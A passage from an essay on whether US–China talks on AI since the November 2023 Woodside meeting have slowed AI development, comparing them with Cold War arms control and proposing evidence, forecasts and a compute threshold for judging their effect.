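Defenders of the talks can reasonably say that the three years since the Woodside meeting of November 2023 are too short a trial. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963. Three years later, in the summer of 1966, the United States was still adding missiles. The hotline proved useful the next year, in the Arab–Israeli war, so the number of missiles would have been a poor measure of its value. The two countries limited missile launchers in 1972 and abolished a class of missiles in 1987.

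But the delay can't excuse every lack of results. The missile limits depended on mutual vulnerability and spy satellites as well as the hotline, and AI talks may not lead to anything similar, however long diplomats wait.

If talks between the United States and China are going to slow AI development eventually, there should be earlier signs of progress, such as regular meetings, named officials responsible for the channel and an agreed definition of an incident. The two governments have made a poor start, even by the slow standards of arms control. They left 28 months between the Geneva talks and the next official round, and they have published no definition of an incident.

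### Would the race have been faster without diplomacy?

Comparing the pace of development before and after the talks can show their effect only if little else changed, but the four big technology companies' annual capital spending rose almost fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Suppose that Epoch's index would have risen by 17 points a year after April 2024 without the talks, and that diplomacy reduced this to the observed 15. The talks would have slowed progress by about 12%, yet the index's rise would still have accelerated from 8 points a year to 15.

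There is no evidence for the 17, and the same argument could defend any policy that seemed to fail. It could also work against the talks. If nervous developers hurried to finish their models before governments agreed on limits, progress might have been slower without diplomacy. Different kinds of evidence would support the different explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
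| Talks prevent crises without slowing AI | Records of a warning that stopped a government from retaliating |
| Talks will slow AI later | Regular meetings and agreed definitions, followed by specific limits |
| The race would have been faster without talks | Projects or budgets that officials reduced because of the talks |
| Talks have had no effect | Internal plans that stayed the same after each meeting |

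Most of this evidence is secret, and some may stay secret for decades. American and Soviet records eventually helped historians understand why the Baruch Plan failed, but records released decades from now will be little help to negotiators in 2026.

In the meantime, the gap in the talks allows a rough test. If official dialogue slows the race, progress should be slower once regular talks resume than it was between the Geneva round and September 2026. Epoch separately estimates progress at about 14 points a year for the two years from September 2024. This could serve as a baseline, since it covers all but the first four months of the gap. There might be enough new models for a comparison by late 2027, but new incidents, chip shortages or American laws could also change the pace.

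Forecasters could help by recording predictions in advance. Before the Miami summit, for example, a group could make two predictions of Epoch's record at the end of 2027, one assuming that Trump and Xi agree on a limit and one assuming that they do not. The difference would show how much effect informed people expected an agreement to have, and the written predictions would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the result afterwards.

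An agreement with a precise limit would be much easier to evaluate. If the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, researchers could compare runs planned just above the limit with runs planned just below it. If the larger runs stopped in both countries while the smaller ones continued, a chip shortage or a fall in investment would be an unlikely explanation, because either would affect runs of both sizes.
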